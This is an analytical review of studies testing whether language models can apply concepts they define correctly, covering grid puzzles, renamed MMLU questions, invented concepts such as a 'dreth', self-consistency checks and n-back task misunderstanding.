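| Guessing | 25% | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the drawn grids, the best models trail people by 39 and 43 points, which fits the researchers' figure of about 40, but on the ARC grids DeepSeek-R1 trails by only 23. Correcting for guessing widens the gap. On the set of 25 concepts, people can answer about 86% of the puzzles without guessing, and o3-mini about 29%.

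GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did equally well on the verbal tasks, but GPT-3.5 was near chance on the grids and GPT-4 was somewhat better on two of the three sets. An evaluator with only the definition scores would have seen no difference between the models.

People had one advantage because they could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of. To give GPT-4o similar help, the researchers had it describe each of the four options before choosing. Its score on the first set of drawn grids fell from 52.3% to 46.0%, so a lack of definitions wasn't holding it back.

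### Were the grids the obstacle?

A model might understand gravity and still fail because it can't tell what a grid shows. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation in several ways.

They first had GPT-4o describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. Human markers accepted 86.7% of its answers. But each puzzle contains three pairs, so if GPT-4o reads a pair correctly 86.7% of the time, it reads all three correctly only 65% of the time. A model that understood every concept but had to guess after any misreading would then score 74%. If the 86.7% applies to single objects and each pair contains two, that score drops to 57%, not far above the 52.3% that GPT-4o achieved. Misreading probably lowers the score by less than these estimates suggest, because a solver can often recognise a concept despite misreading one object, but it could still explain a good part of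 the gap.

GPT-4 next received solved puzzles about other concepts to familiarize it with the format. Its score on the drawn grids fell from 41.3% to 39.5% with three examples and to 32.8% with nine. This is decent evidence that unfamiliarity with the format wasn't its only problem. However, a few examples are unlikely to teach a model to see shapes in rows of digits.

The fine-tuning experiments should have addressed that. The researchers trained models on 3,000 synthetic pairs of grids, with questions about features such as a grid's size and the position of its corners, and separately on the ARC puzzles. Accuracy afterwards was between 20.9% and 25.5%. But they trained only Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which had scored at chance before fine-tuning. A small model that scores at chance may lack several things it needs for the task, in which case supplying one of them won't raise its score.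 Fine-tuning GPT-4o would have been far more informative.

In a final experiment, the researchers gave models labelled drawings of the same concepts before testing them on 80 of the ARC puzzles. Accuracy fell from 42.9% to 40.0% for GPT-4, from 40.4% to 37.1% for GPT-4o, and from 22.1% to 20.9% for Llama 3, which they fine-tuned on the drawings. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign that the models learned superficial correlations. But each drop amounts to between one and three puzzles, so it is safer to say that the examples didn't help.

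The experiments show that a little practice with grids doesn't close the gap. They don't rule out that the format lowers scores, and some of PhysiCo's results suggest it does. The model o1 recognised surface tension in 30% of the puzzles when the grids came as text and in 90% when they came as images. For levers the figures were 17% and 67%. There are only ten puzzles about surface tension and six about levers, but a model can hardly understand surface tension in images and not in text. DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the task. It tried to find a rule that would predict each output grid exactly, which works for ARC puzzles but not for free drawings of a physical process. The researchers think a clearer prompt might fix this.

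Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found a much larger effect of format. They used ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them as text but only 5.6% as images, or 29.2% when it could also run Python code. People, who saw images, solved 73.0%. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer, and found that models working from images often stated the intended rule but failed to draw the result. Models working from text could get the right answer without using the intended rule. In a puzzle about the middle colour, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded by sorting the numbers that stood for the colours. A model's score on the grids can therefore understate or overstate its grasp of a concept.

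PhysiCo shows that a model can describe a concept flawlessly and still fail to recognise it in a grid. The researchers never measured recall, so the result does not settle whether the models were reciting the descriptions. It also does not settle whether they failed on the grids because they didn't understand the physics.

### Newer models on similar puzzles

Nobody seems to have published PhysiCo scores for the leading models of late 2026. The closest substitute is *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), a set of 200 grid puzzles based on things like buoyancy, levers, melting ice and cats. The solver has to produce the output grid, which is harder than choosing one concept from four, as in PhysiCo. GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 29.2%, Grok 4.1 Fast 18.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 7.2%. Undergraduates got 58.4% of their answers right.

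The ten-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the students understates the difference, because each model had 12 attempts at each puzzle, across four kinds of prompt, and each student had one. However, Gemini's score rises to 43.1% if markers forgive one or two stray cells, so many of its failures were drawing slips. It also identified the idea behind every pulley puzzle but solved only 67% of them. Chen and colleagues caution that ARCANA doesn't test physics as such. For example, a solver can complete the puzzle based on Kepler's second law by noticing that a purple area stays the same size.

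Progress on grid puzzles in general has been very fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on an interactive version in which the solver has to discover the goal. Although these puzzles don't require physical concepts and specialised systems won the competition, a 40-point gap measured on GPT-4o and o1 is weak evidence about current models.

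Smaller models remain uneven. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, partly because the originals have been public since 2023 and models may have trained on them. Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tried, got 63.5% of the test grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its errors were spread at random, it would have solved all ten in only about 1%, so it seems to have found the rule in some puzzles and not in others, which a single test item per concept would not have shown.

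### MMLU-SR: the same questions with the names removed

In *MMLU-SR*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) replaced important terms in the questions of MMLU, a multi-subject exam, with arbitrary words and defined each new word. They reasoned that someone who understands a concept can still think about it under another name if given a definition. For example, one original question asks which disease's carriers an enzyme assay can identify. The new version defines "Hat" as a laboratory technique that measures enzyme activity, then asks what Hat can identify.

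| Model | Original | Terms replaced in the question | Terms replaced in the answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.5% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 61.6% | 52.0% | 45.9% |

When both were replaced, the seven models tested lost between 14 and 22 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand poorly and rely on memorised terms, but two features of the test make that conclusion doubtful.

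First, many definitions carry less information than the names they replace. The right answer to the enzyme question is Tay-Sachs disease, which results from the lack of a particular enzyme. The altered version calls this option "Dummy" and defines it as a rare genetic disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. That definition also fits other diseases and doesn't mention an enzyme. GPT-4 took it for Huntington's disease and chose another option. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of comprehension, but a doctor could have interpreted the definition the same way. GPT-3.5 drafted the definitions, and people corrected about 4% of them.

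The other is the extra work of keeping track of up to five new words in a single question. The questions about moral scenarios show how much this can matter. Wang and colleagues replaced only "True" and "False" in them, with "Jack" and "Luck", and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 14.3%. This drop doesn't show that GPT-4o fails to understand "true". Guessing among four options would give 25%, so probably either the model was systematically mixing up the labels or the altered items were faulty. GPT-4o's average across subjects fell by 8.8 points when the answers changed, and this subject accounts for 1.2 of them because all subjects have equal weight.

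A simple control, telling the model only that "Hat" means "enzyme assay", would separate the two explanations, because the model would have to track a new word but would lose no knowledge. Any drop in score under that condition would come from tracking, and only the rest of the original drop could reflect poor comprehension. Wang and colleagues didn't run this control or test any people. They did warn Gemini 1.0 Pro that words would have arbitrary meanings, which changed its scores by less than one point, so surprise wasn't the cause.

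Newer models seem to keep track of supplied definitions easily, although nobody appears to have rerun MMLU-SR on them. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-6-astra 456 questions about the vocabulary of a fictional trading desk and restaurant group. It got 18.2% wrong without definitions and 1.8% wrong with them. Each question centres on a single term, so these questions require less tracking than MMLU-SR's. Real documents are also harder. Definitions from commercial contracts reduced GPT-5.6-terra's errors only from 21.3% to 16.0%, though some of those questions had faulty answer keys.

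### Four checks, from the cheapest to the strictest

An evaluator can test for remembered wording by paraphrasing a question without changing what it takes to answer it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewrote each of 100 MMLU questions twice, once in entirely different words and once describing the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on both versions. For a definition test, the indirect version might ask what condition the equilibrium named after the mathematician in *A Beautiful Mind* places on each player. A wrong answer could then come from not knowing the film. A right answer isn't conclusive either, because the training text contains Nash equilibrium in dozens of phrasings. Paraphrasing can therefore detect a model that remembers only one wording, but a model that remembers many could still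 pass.

**Invented concepts.** A model can't have memorised a concept that the evaluator has just made up. A good one stays close to the original, so that it needs the same skills, but gives different answers. Take this definition:

> A *dreth* is a pair of actions, one for each player, from which exactly one player would get a higher payoff by switching alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair from which *neither* player would. To turn the definition into a use item, the evaluator needs a table in which likely misreadings give different answers. The example game won't do, because its two dreths are also its two Pareto-efficient outcomes. Lowering Column's payoff for (Down, Right) from 3 to 1 fixes this:

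| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

At (Up, Left), neither player gains by switching, so it is the Nash equilibrium. At (Up, Right), Column would gain by moving to Left (2 instead of 1) but Row would lose by moving to Down. At (Down, Right), Row would gain by moving to Up (4 instead of 3) but Column would lose by moving to Left. At (Down, Left), both would gain by switching. The dreths are therefore (Up, Right) and (Down, Right). A model that reads "exactly one" as "at least one" will add (Down, Left), and a model that looks for Pareto-efficient outcomes will answer (Up, Left) and (Up, Right).

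Asking about the same table in four ways shows where a failure comes from:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "List every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium." | (Up, Left) |
| "List every pair of actions from which exactly one player would get a higher payoff by switching alone." | (Up, Right), (Down, Right) |
| The definition of a dreth, then "List every dreth." | (Up, Right), (Down, Right) |
| The same definition with "Nash equilibrium" in place of "dreth", then "List every Nash equilibrium." | (Up, Right), (Down, Right) |

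A model that fails when the rule has no name has trouble with the comparisons or the table. If it succeeds there but fails when asked about dreths, the new word is the problem. If it handles dreths but answers (Up, Left) when "Nash equilibrium" is given the new meaning, the remembered meaning has overridden the one in the prompt. If it fails only on the ordinary question, it can work from a definition but probably has the wrong one for Nash equilibrium. A slip could make the result from a single table misleading, so the evaluator should have a program generate about twenty tables, discard those on which the misreadings give the right answer, and mark the replies.

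A model that succeeds with dreths can apply a definition of the same kind as that of a Nash equilibrium, wherever the definition came from. This is usually what the evaluator wants to know, although the result doesn't establish whether the model is reciting when it defines a Nash equilibrium.

**Altered definitions of familiar terms.** The last question in the table is of an older type. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task that redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models of the time did worse than smaller ones, and more than half of the model families scored at or below chance at their largest size. Wu and Xiao used redefinition questions from that task in their study. GPT-6-astra hardly ever failed on them, and GPT-5.6-terra scored 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were following the prompt when they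 used the new one.

The strongest models will therefore pass easy items of this type, so the evaluator needs items that take some reasoning. The deletions and word swaps that Ejaz and colleagues used to falsify definitions can supply candidates, but the model now has to follow the altered definition instead of judging it. The evaluator should state the new meaning outright, because repeating the question may not reveal that a model lacks it. Wu and Xiao found that when DeepSeek V4 Flash was given redefined common words without their definitions, 44% of its errors recurred in all ten repeats.

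**Concepts coined after training.** New terms from recent papers or product manuals test the model on material that people actually use, but this check is the hardest to run cleanly. The evaluator has to know when the model's training data ends (April 30, 2026 for GPT-6-astra), switch off web search, and establish when the concept first appeared, which may be earlier than the document's date. Wu and Xiao drew some questions from the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange, parts of which were newer than the models' training data. They still couldn't rule out memorisation, because the exchange had released the software in 2025 and earlier versions of the rules may have been public. Many new terms are also made of old words, so a model can guess their meaning. The evaluator can measure this by asking for the definition before supplying it, and leave out the terms the model gets right.

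## Checking whether a model agrees with itself about a concept

All the checks described so far need a person or program to determine the right answer. An evaluator can avoid this by asking a model for an instance of a concept and then, in a fresh conversation, asking the same model whether that text is an instance. If the model rejects its own text, it made a mistake in at least one of the two steps.

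For the game, the evaluator could ask for a payoff table in which (Down, Right) is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, then paste the table into a new conversation and ask whether (Down, Right) is an equilibrium. The conversation has to be new because a model that sees its earlier claim may just repeat it.

Suppose the model treats an equilibrium as the outcome that is best for both players. It could write the original example game, in which (Down, Right) gives each player a payoff of 3, and then confirm that (Down, Right) is an equilibrium. Its two answers would be consistent, but both would be wrong.

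*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally defines a model as consistent with a set of beliefs about which answers are valid if it accepts exactly those answers as a judge and produces only those answers as a writer. The definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true.

### The incoherence test

Mancoridis and colleagues used this check to find out whether models failed their potemkin benchmark because they consistently applied a slightly wrong idea of a concept or because they applied conflicting ideas at different times. They asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts, 2,880 texts in all, and then asked each model whether its own texts were instances. The incoherence score is twice the share of verdicts that conflicted with the original request, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score expected from random guessing.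 The last two columns of the table come from another procedure, described below.

| Model | Incoherence score | Conflicting verdicts | Score on MMLU procedure | Conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
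| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| Overall | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

Half of the requests are for non-instances, so a model that calls everything an instance will score 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, but the combined score doesn't show whether it was guessing or giving nearly every text the same verdict. Separate rates for instances and non-instances would show which it was.

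Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken. This conclusion fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o much better than the other seven models, whose verdicts matched the request more than 90% of the time.

A conflict also doesn't show which step went wrong. When GPT-4o rhymed "soft" with "out" and then recognised that they don't rhyme, the mistake was in the writing. A model that makes mistakes but recognises them will therefore get a poor score. This may be why incoherence ranks the models so differently from the benchmark. Of the seven models that were given both tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the least coherent but made the fewest mistakes in editing. Qwen2-VL did worst at classification and generation, yet its incoherence score was only 0.13.

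### Producing and judging as separate skills

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, had already hypothesized that models learn to write like experts by imitating expert text, without needing to understand it, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can write about it well. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two ways.

One test compared writing an answer with picking it from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. Accuracy at picking depended heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the other summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

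In the other test, a model answered questions about text it had just written. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends building a house spent years "sketching designs", then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

The evidence about people is weaker. West and colleagues took the reference answers from the datasets and hired other people to do the picking, so the results can't show that a person who writes well also judges well. They also assumed, without testing, that people can answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

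The rhyme example shows that judging isn't always a model's weaker skill. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that models that are better at answering aren't always better at checking answers. OpenAI's o3, for instance, was a better checker than Gemini 2.5 Pro. So an evaluator can't assume that either step of a self-check is the reliable one.

### The MMLU procedure and the lower bound

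Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the check so that it doesn't need a prepared list of concepts:

1. The model answers a question from the MMLU exam. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. It writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It rewrites each answer to include a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions. It should accept the original answer and reject the altered one.

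The researchers include the altered answers to catch a model that approves everything. Overall, 31% of the grades went against expectation, and the researchers double that figure to get 0.62.

In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, one of whom says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude answered that they were third cousins, then rejected that answer. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. The grandchildren of two brothers are second cousins, and the brothers' great-grandchildren, like the two people in the question, are third cousins.

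The researchers call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding. Whenever the grader rejects an answer, the model has misunderstood the concept, either when it answered (if the answer was wrong) or when it graded (if the answer was right). The procedure may miss other misunderstandings, because the grader can accept a wrong answer.

This argument works for mistakes if each question has one right answer, but it works for misunderstandings only if every mistake is a misunderstanding. The bound is also 31%, not 0.62, and each conflict could have arisen at more than one step. For example, if a model got 19% of its answers wrong and, independently, got 19% of its grades wrong, about 31% of the grades on its original answers would conflict with them.

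A model can contradict itself because a question is ambiguous, even if it understands the concept. For example, the answer to "If both players have a dominant strategy, does the game have exactly one equilibrium?" is yes for strict dominance, but weak dominance can allow other equilibria. A model that assumes strict dominance when it answers and weak dominance when it grades will disagree with itself. The grading prompt makes this more likely because it instructs the model to accept only answers that are completely correct, including the reasoning. Mancoridis and colleagues report that irrelevant questions did not seem to be a problem, but a relevant question can still have two defensible answers.

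The altered answers cause a different problem. The published argument covers only rejections, but a conflict over an altered answer means that the grader accepted it. Sometimes the grader is right to accept it because the alteration failed, for example when the model removed a detail that didn't matter. If one alteration in five failed, a model that answered and graded perfectly would still produce conflicts in 10% of grades and score 0.20. Someone who understands a concept should be able to say something false about it, but the prompt asks for a subtle error, which is harder to write, and Ejaz and colleagues' shortened definitions show how easily an attempt to make a statement false can leave it acceptable.

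Some conflicts will also be slips, such as a wrong multiplication, which repeating each step a few times would help to identify. Someone should read a sample of the conflicts and sort them by cause. Without that, 31% can only be read as a lower bound on how often something went wrong, and the share due to misunderstanding could be much smaller.

### Why o3-mini did well on one test and badly on the other

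o3-mini conflicted with its own examples 1.5% of the time and with its expected grades 33% of the time. The online critic of the potemkin benchmark, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, noticed that reasoning models were more coherent than comparable models but did no better on the MMLU procedure, and asked for an explanation.

o3-mini isn't an isolated case. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models but gives no sign that the tests measure the same thing.

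The most likely explanation is that the incoherence test lets the model choose an easy example. Asked for a game with strictly dominant strategies, it can give the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known textbook game, and it will recognise that game later. A reasoning model can also check its example before giving it. In the MMLU procedure, the model has to answer probing questions it wrote itself and then find errors it wrote to be hard to spot, so a model that is good at writing subtle errors makes its own grading harder.

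Strict grading could also be responsible, since a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to find fault with an open-ended answer. The combined score can't distinguish these explanations. All of o3-mini's conflicts could have come from accepting about two-thirds of the altered answers, or from rejecting about two-thirds of its own original answers. Publishing the two rates separately would show which kind of conflict was more common, and having a second model grade the same answers would show whether the answers or the grades were wrong.

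### Twelve tests of self-agreement

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the check to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers took questions from five benchmarks on general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. Each model named the concept behind each question in at most three words, which produced 491 concepts. The researchers then ran 12 tests with 3,951 instances in total, or about 33 for each model on each test.

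There are three kinds of tests. In the multiple-choice tests, the model edits a question so that a different option becomes correct, then solves the edited question. In the rationale tests, it writes an answer with a particular kind of explanation, such as a wrong one, then judges whether the explanation is of that kind. In the ontological tests, it writes examples or properties of a concept, then checks them.

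Mancoridis and Hitzig correct each agreement rate *C* for guessing, using the rate *p* expected by chance:

corrected agreement = (*C* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

They set *p* to 1/2 for yes-or-no judgements and to 1/5 or 1/4 for the multiple-choice tests. Agreement of 90% on a yes-or-no test therefore becomes 0.80, and anything below 50% becomes negative. These are the averages over the ten models for the yes-or-no tests:

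| What the model writes and then has to confirm | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound explanation | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 46% | −0.08 |
| A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes that it has | 89% | 0.78 |
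| An example and at least one attribute that it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties | 89% | 0.77 |

The multiple-choice results also varied with the edit the model had to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" in 77% of the questions it had edited to make that option correct. When it had to make the option listed before the original answer correct, it chose that option only 44% of the time.

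The results are fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, on average 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common result. But the correction for chance doesn't account for a model's tendency to say yes. In all ten tests in the table, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would score a perfect 1.00 on each. The 2025 incoherence test would have given that model the same score as one that guessed. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating self-consistency from this tendency needs more work.

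The two attribute tests partly solve this problem because they use the same format with opposite aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed all the examples it had written to lack an attribute, but only 39% of those it had written to have every attribute. It seems to have been very strict about attributes, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about software definitions.

Many conflicts may also have little to do with concepts. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a soccer pitch's six-yard line as an example, with attributes such as "frequently observed" and "strategically important", then denied that the line had all of them. Whether the line is frequently observed is hardly a question about a concept.

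The test with incomplete explanations has the lowest score and the least clear answers. GPT-5 had to diagnose a girl's knee pain and leave something essential out of its explanation. It listed her age, her injury and several symptoms but not the revealing X-ray finding, and then judged that the explanation wasn't incomplete. GPT-5.1 recommended admitting a man with lung disease to hospital, listed his symptoms and abnormal vital signs, and judged its explanation incomplete. The researchers count only GPT-5.1 as consistent, but its explanation doesn't seem any less complete than GPT-5's. They checked whether models had followed format instructions, and a hand review of 20 outputs found no violations. That check deliberately ignored content, so it can't show how often a model failed to write the flawed explanation it was asked for.

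### Self-agreement and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more self-consistent models are also more reliable, which would make self-consistency a useful guide to choosing models. They used 215 physician-validated mistakes from medical conversations with AI systems. In one, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness, and the model focused on anxiety and made its advice about emergency care conditional. The researchers calculated the share of relevant mistakes each model reproduced for each of 49 medical concepts, dividing each mistake evenly among its concepts so that it counted only once. They compared this share with the model's average self-consistency on the 12 tests.

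Models that were more self-consistent reproduced *more* mistakes. The coefficient on self-consistency was 1.116 in a regression that controlled for accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A difference of 0.2 in self-consistency, roughly one standard deviation, is associated with 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, which would be a rise from 50% to about 56%. The control for medical knowledge is fairly weak because accuracy on MedQA averaged 90%, leaving little room for models to differ.

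The strength of the evidence depends on which results are treated as related. Treating only results for the same concept as related gives a p-value below one in a million, but also treating results from the same model as related raises it to 0.036. The second figure is more relevant because the pattern comes from differences between models, and there are very few models. A common correction for having only ten groups raises the p-value further, to about 0.07.

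Mancoridis and Hitzig give the number of models as ten in one place but report in another that they dropped Gemini 3 Pro from this analysis, so there may have been only nine. Nine models and 49 concepts would make 441 pairs, one more than the 440 they analysed.

When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the association disappeared (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). So, as they point out, a model's self-consistency on a concept such as seizures doesn't predict how many mistakes it will make about that concept. This may be partly because the measure is noisy. Each model seems to have taken each test only once per concept, and the 12 results are barely correlated. If they were uncorrelated, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the actual figure is 0.21.

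Much of the association between models comes from the test with incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this test to medical answers that leave out urgent warnings. But a model passes the test by *recognising* that its explanation is incomplete, and models that notice gaps would presumably leave out fewer warnings.

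A possible explanation is that some models are thorough even when told not to be. They would fail the test because their explanations weren't incomplete, and they would also leave out fewer warnings. Physicians could check this by rating the explanations without knowing which model wrote them. If this is right, the test penalises models for being usefully thorough, and the result gives little reason to distrust self-consistency in general.

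### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Studies that ask a model the same question repeatedly give stronger evidence that a model can be consistent and still wrong. They test a different kind of consistency, because the model answers again instead of judging its own work.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 variants of finance questions, with changes such as paraphrased wording and reordered options. Of the 2,014 wrong results, 60% came with high consistency across the variants. Consistency was still informative, since the error rate was about 6% where it was high and 34% where it was low. Most errors were in the high-consistency group because nearly 90% of all results were.

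For some models, agreement is a much weaker sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each question in each run. On difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Here too, the more consistent model was not the more reliable one, since the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often.

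Asking the model to judge its own answer doesn't solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. They asked four small open models how likely their answers were to be true, and measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors, but only 0.53 to 0.75 for repeated ones. Self-checks are therefore weaker on repeated errors, the kind a real misunderstanding should produce. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

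A judge from another model family helps, but it can still share some of the model's errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Tan and colleagues found repeated errors by Qwen2.5-14B. But Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, when about 45 would be expected if the models failed independently.

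For the request to write a game in which (Down, Right) is an equilibrium, there are four possible results:

| | The model accepts its table | The model rejects its table |
|---|---|---|
| (Down, Right) is an equilibrium | Right both times | Wrote correctly, judged wrongly |
| (Down, Right) is not an equilibrium | Wrong both times, perhaps from one misunderstanding | Wrote wrongly, judged correctly |

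The self-check shows only whether the model accepts its own text as an example of the concept, not whether the text really is one. A short program can check that for payoff tables, but for haiku or psychological biases someone has to mark a sample by hand. The sample should include plenty of texts that the model accepted, because the self-check has already flagged the others.

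## Finding out why definition scores and task results disagree

A potemkin rate measures how often a model misuses concepts it has defined correctly. An evaluator also needs to know the cause to fix the problem or judge how serious it is. This section separates four causes because each has its own test.

| Cause | What it could look like in the game | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistook the task | It looks for the cell with the highest total payoff | See whether its wrong answers are right answers to another question |
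| It didn't use the definition | It picks a cell without checking whether either player would switch | Put the definition in the prompt |
| It couldn't carry out the steps | It checks every cell but gets a comparison wrong | Ask for each step separately |
| The answer format got in the way | It finds the right cell but reports it in the wrong form | Ask for the same answer in another format |

The evaluator should first check that the answers marked wrong are really wrong. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell when an expression such as "off the hook" is an idiom and when it is literal. Annotators then reread a sample of 15 supposed errors per model from each of two datasets. They accepted between 33% and 60% of these answers for the three larger models, because the answer key was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous, but none for the smallest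 model. A better model makes fewer real errors, so faulty keys account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

### Mistaking the task

Psychologists use the n-back task to measure working memory. A participant sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the sequence k, a, k, the last letter is a match in the 2-back task but not in the 1-back task. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, and concluded that its working memory is limited to about three items, much like a person's.

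Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, examined another possibility, that some models were doing the wrong task. They ran 50 trials for each version of the task, giving the model instructions, a worked example of 24 letters, and then a new sequence of 24. After every letter, the model had to name the current letter and the letter *n* places back, and say whether they matched. Eight letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right two-thirds of the time. They therefore scored the letter the model named as *n* places back, rather than its verdict.

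| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

To find out which task the models were doing, the researchers relied on the probability that a language model assigns to any continuation of a text, including one it would not have written. They gave a model the 2-back instructions and then three ready-made sets of answers, which were correct for the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks respectively. They measured the probability the model assigned to the letters in each set. If it had understood the instructions, it should have assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers. The table shows which answers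 received the highest probability from a weak, an intermediate and a strong model.

| Model, under 2-back instructions | Instructions only | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1-back | 1-back |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1-back | 2-back |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2-back | 2-back |

The results for 3-back were similar. The models' answers also fit this pattern. In the 2-back trials, Qwen 1.5 14B did the 1-back task instead, naming the letter one place back nearly every time from start to finish.

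Gemma started out doing the 2-back task, but by about halfway through a trial it was naming the letter one place back more often than the letter two places back. To test whether its earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers wrote its early answers themselves. The more 1-back answers they included, the more 1-back answers Gemma gave afterwards. Including correct answers had a much weaker effect.

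Llama 3.1 70B kept to the task even when the researchers made it much harder. At 10-back, it still named the right letter 57% of the time. For every version up to 9-back, it assigned higher probability to the answers for that version than to the answers for any of the other nine. Its mistakes on these versions therefore seem to come from difficulty doing the task rather than from misunderstanding it.

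The evidence that Qwen misunderstood the task is less complete. The model might have understood the instructions but been unable to locate the letter two places back. Hu and Lewis gave it practice sequences of only four letters, which leave little to remember, and explained the right answers after each mistake. In ten attempts, it never got two sequences in a row right. But its answers in the published conversation don't fit the 1-back task perfectly either. In sequences such as v, n, c, n, Qwen correctly matched the last letter with the one two places back, perhaps because the repetition stood out.

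Hu and Lewis also tried an answer format in which the model recites the most recent letters before comparing them, and even the weak models improved greatly. That format makes the task clearer, but it also makes the letter easier to find, so either change could explain the improvement. They conclude only that misunderstanding at least partly explains the poor results.

Their measure detects two things that a definition question would miss. It identifies which task the model is doing instead of the assigned one, whereas a correct definition of "2-back" would only have ruled out ignorance of the term. It also detects when the model drifts into a different task partway through. Gemma could have defined the task perfectly before the first letter and still have been doing another one by the twelfth.

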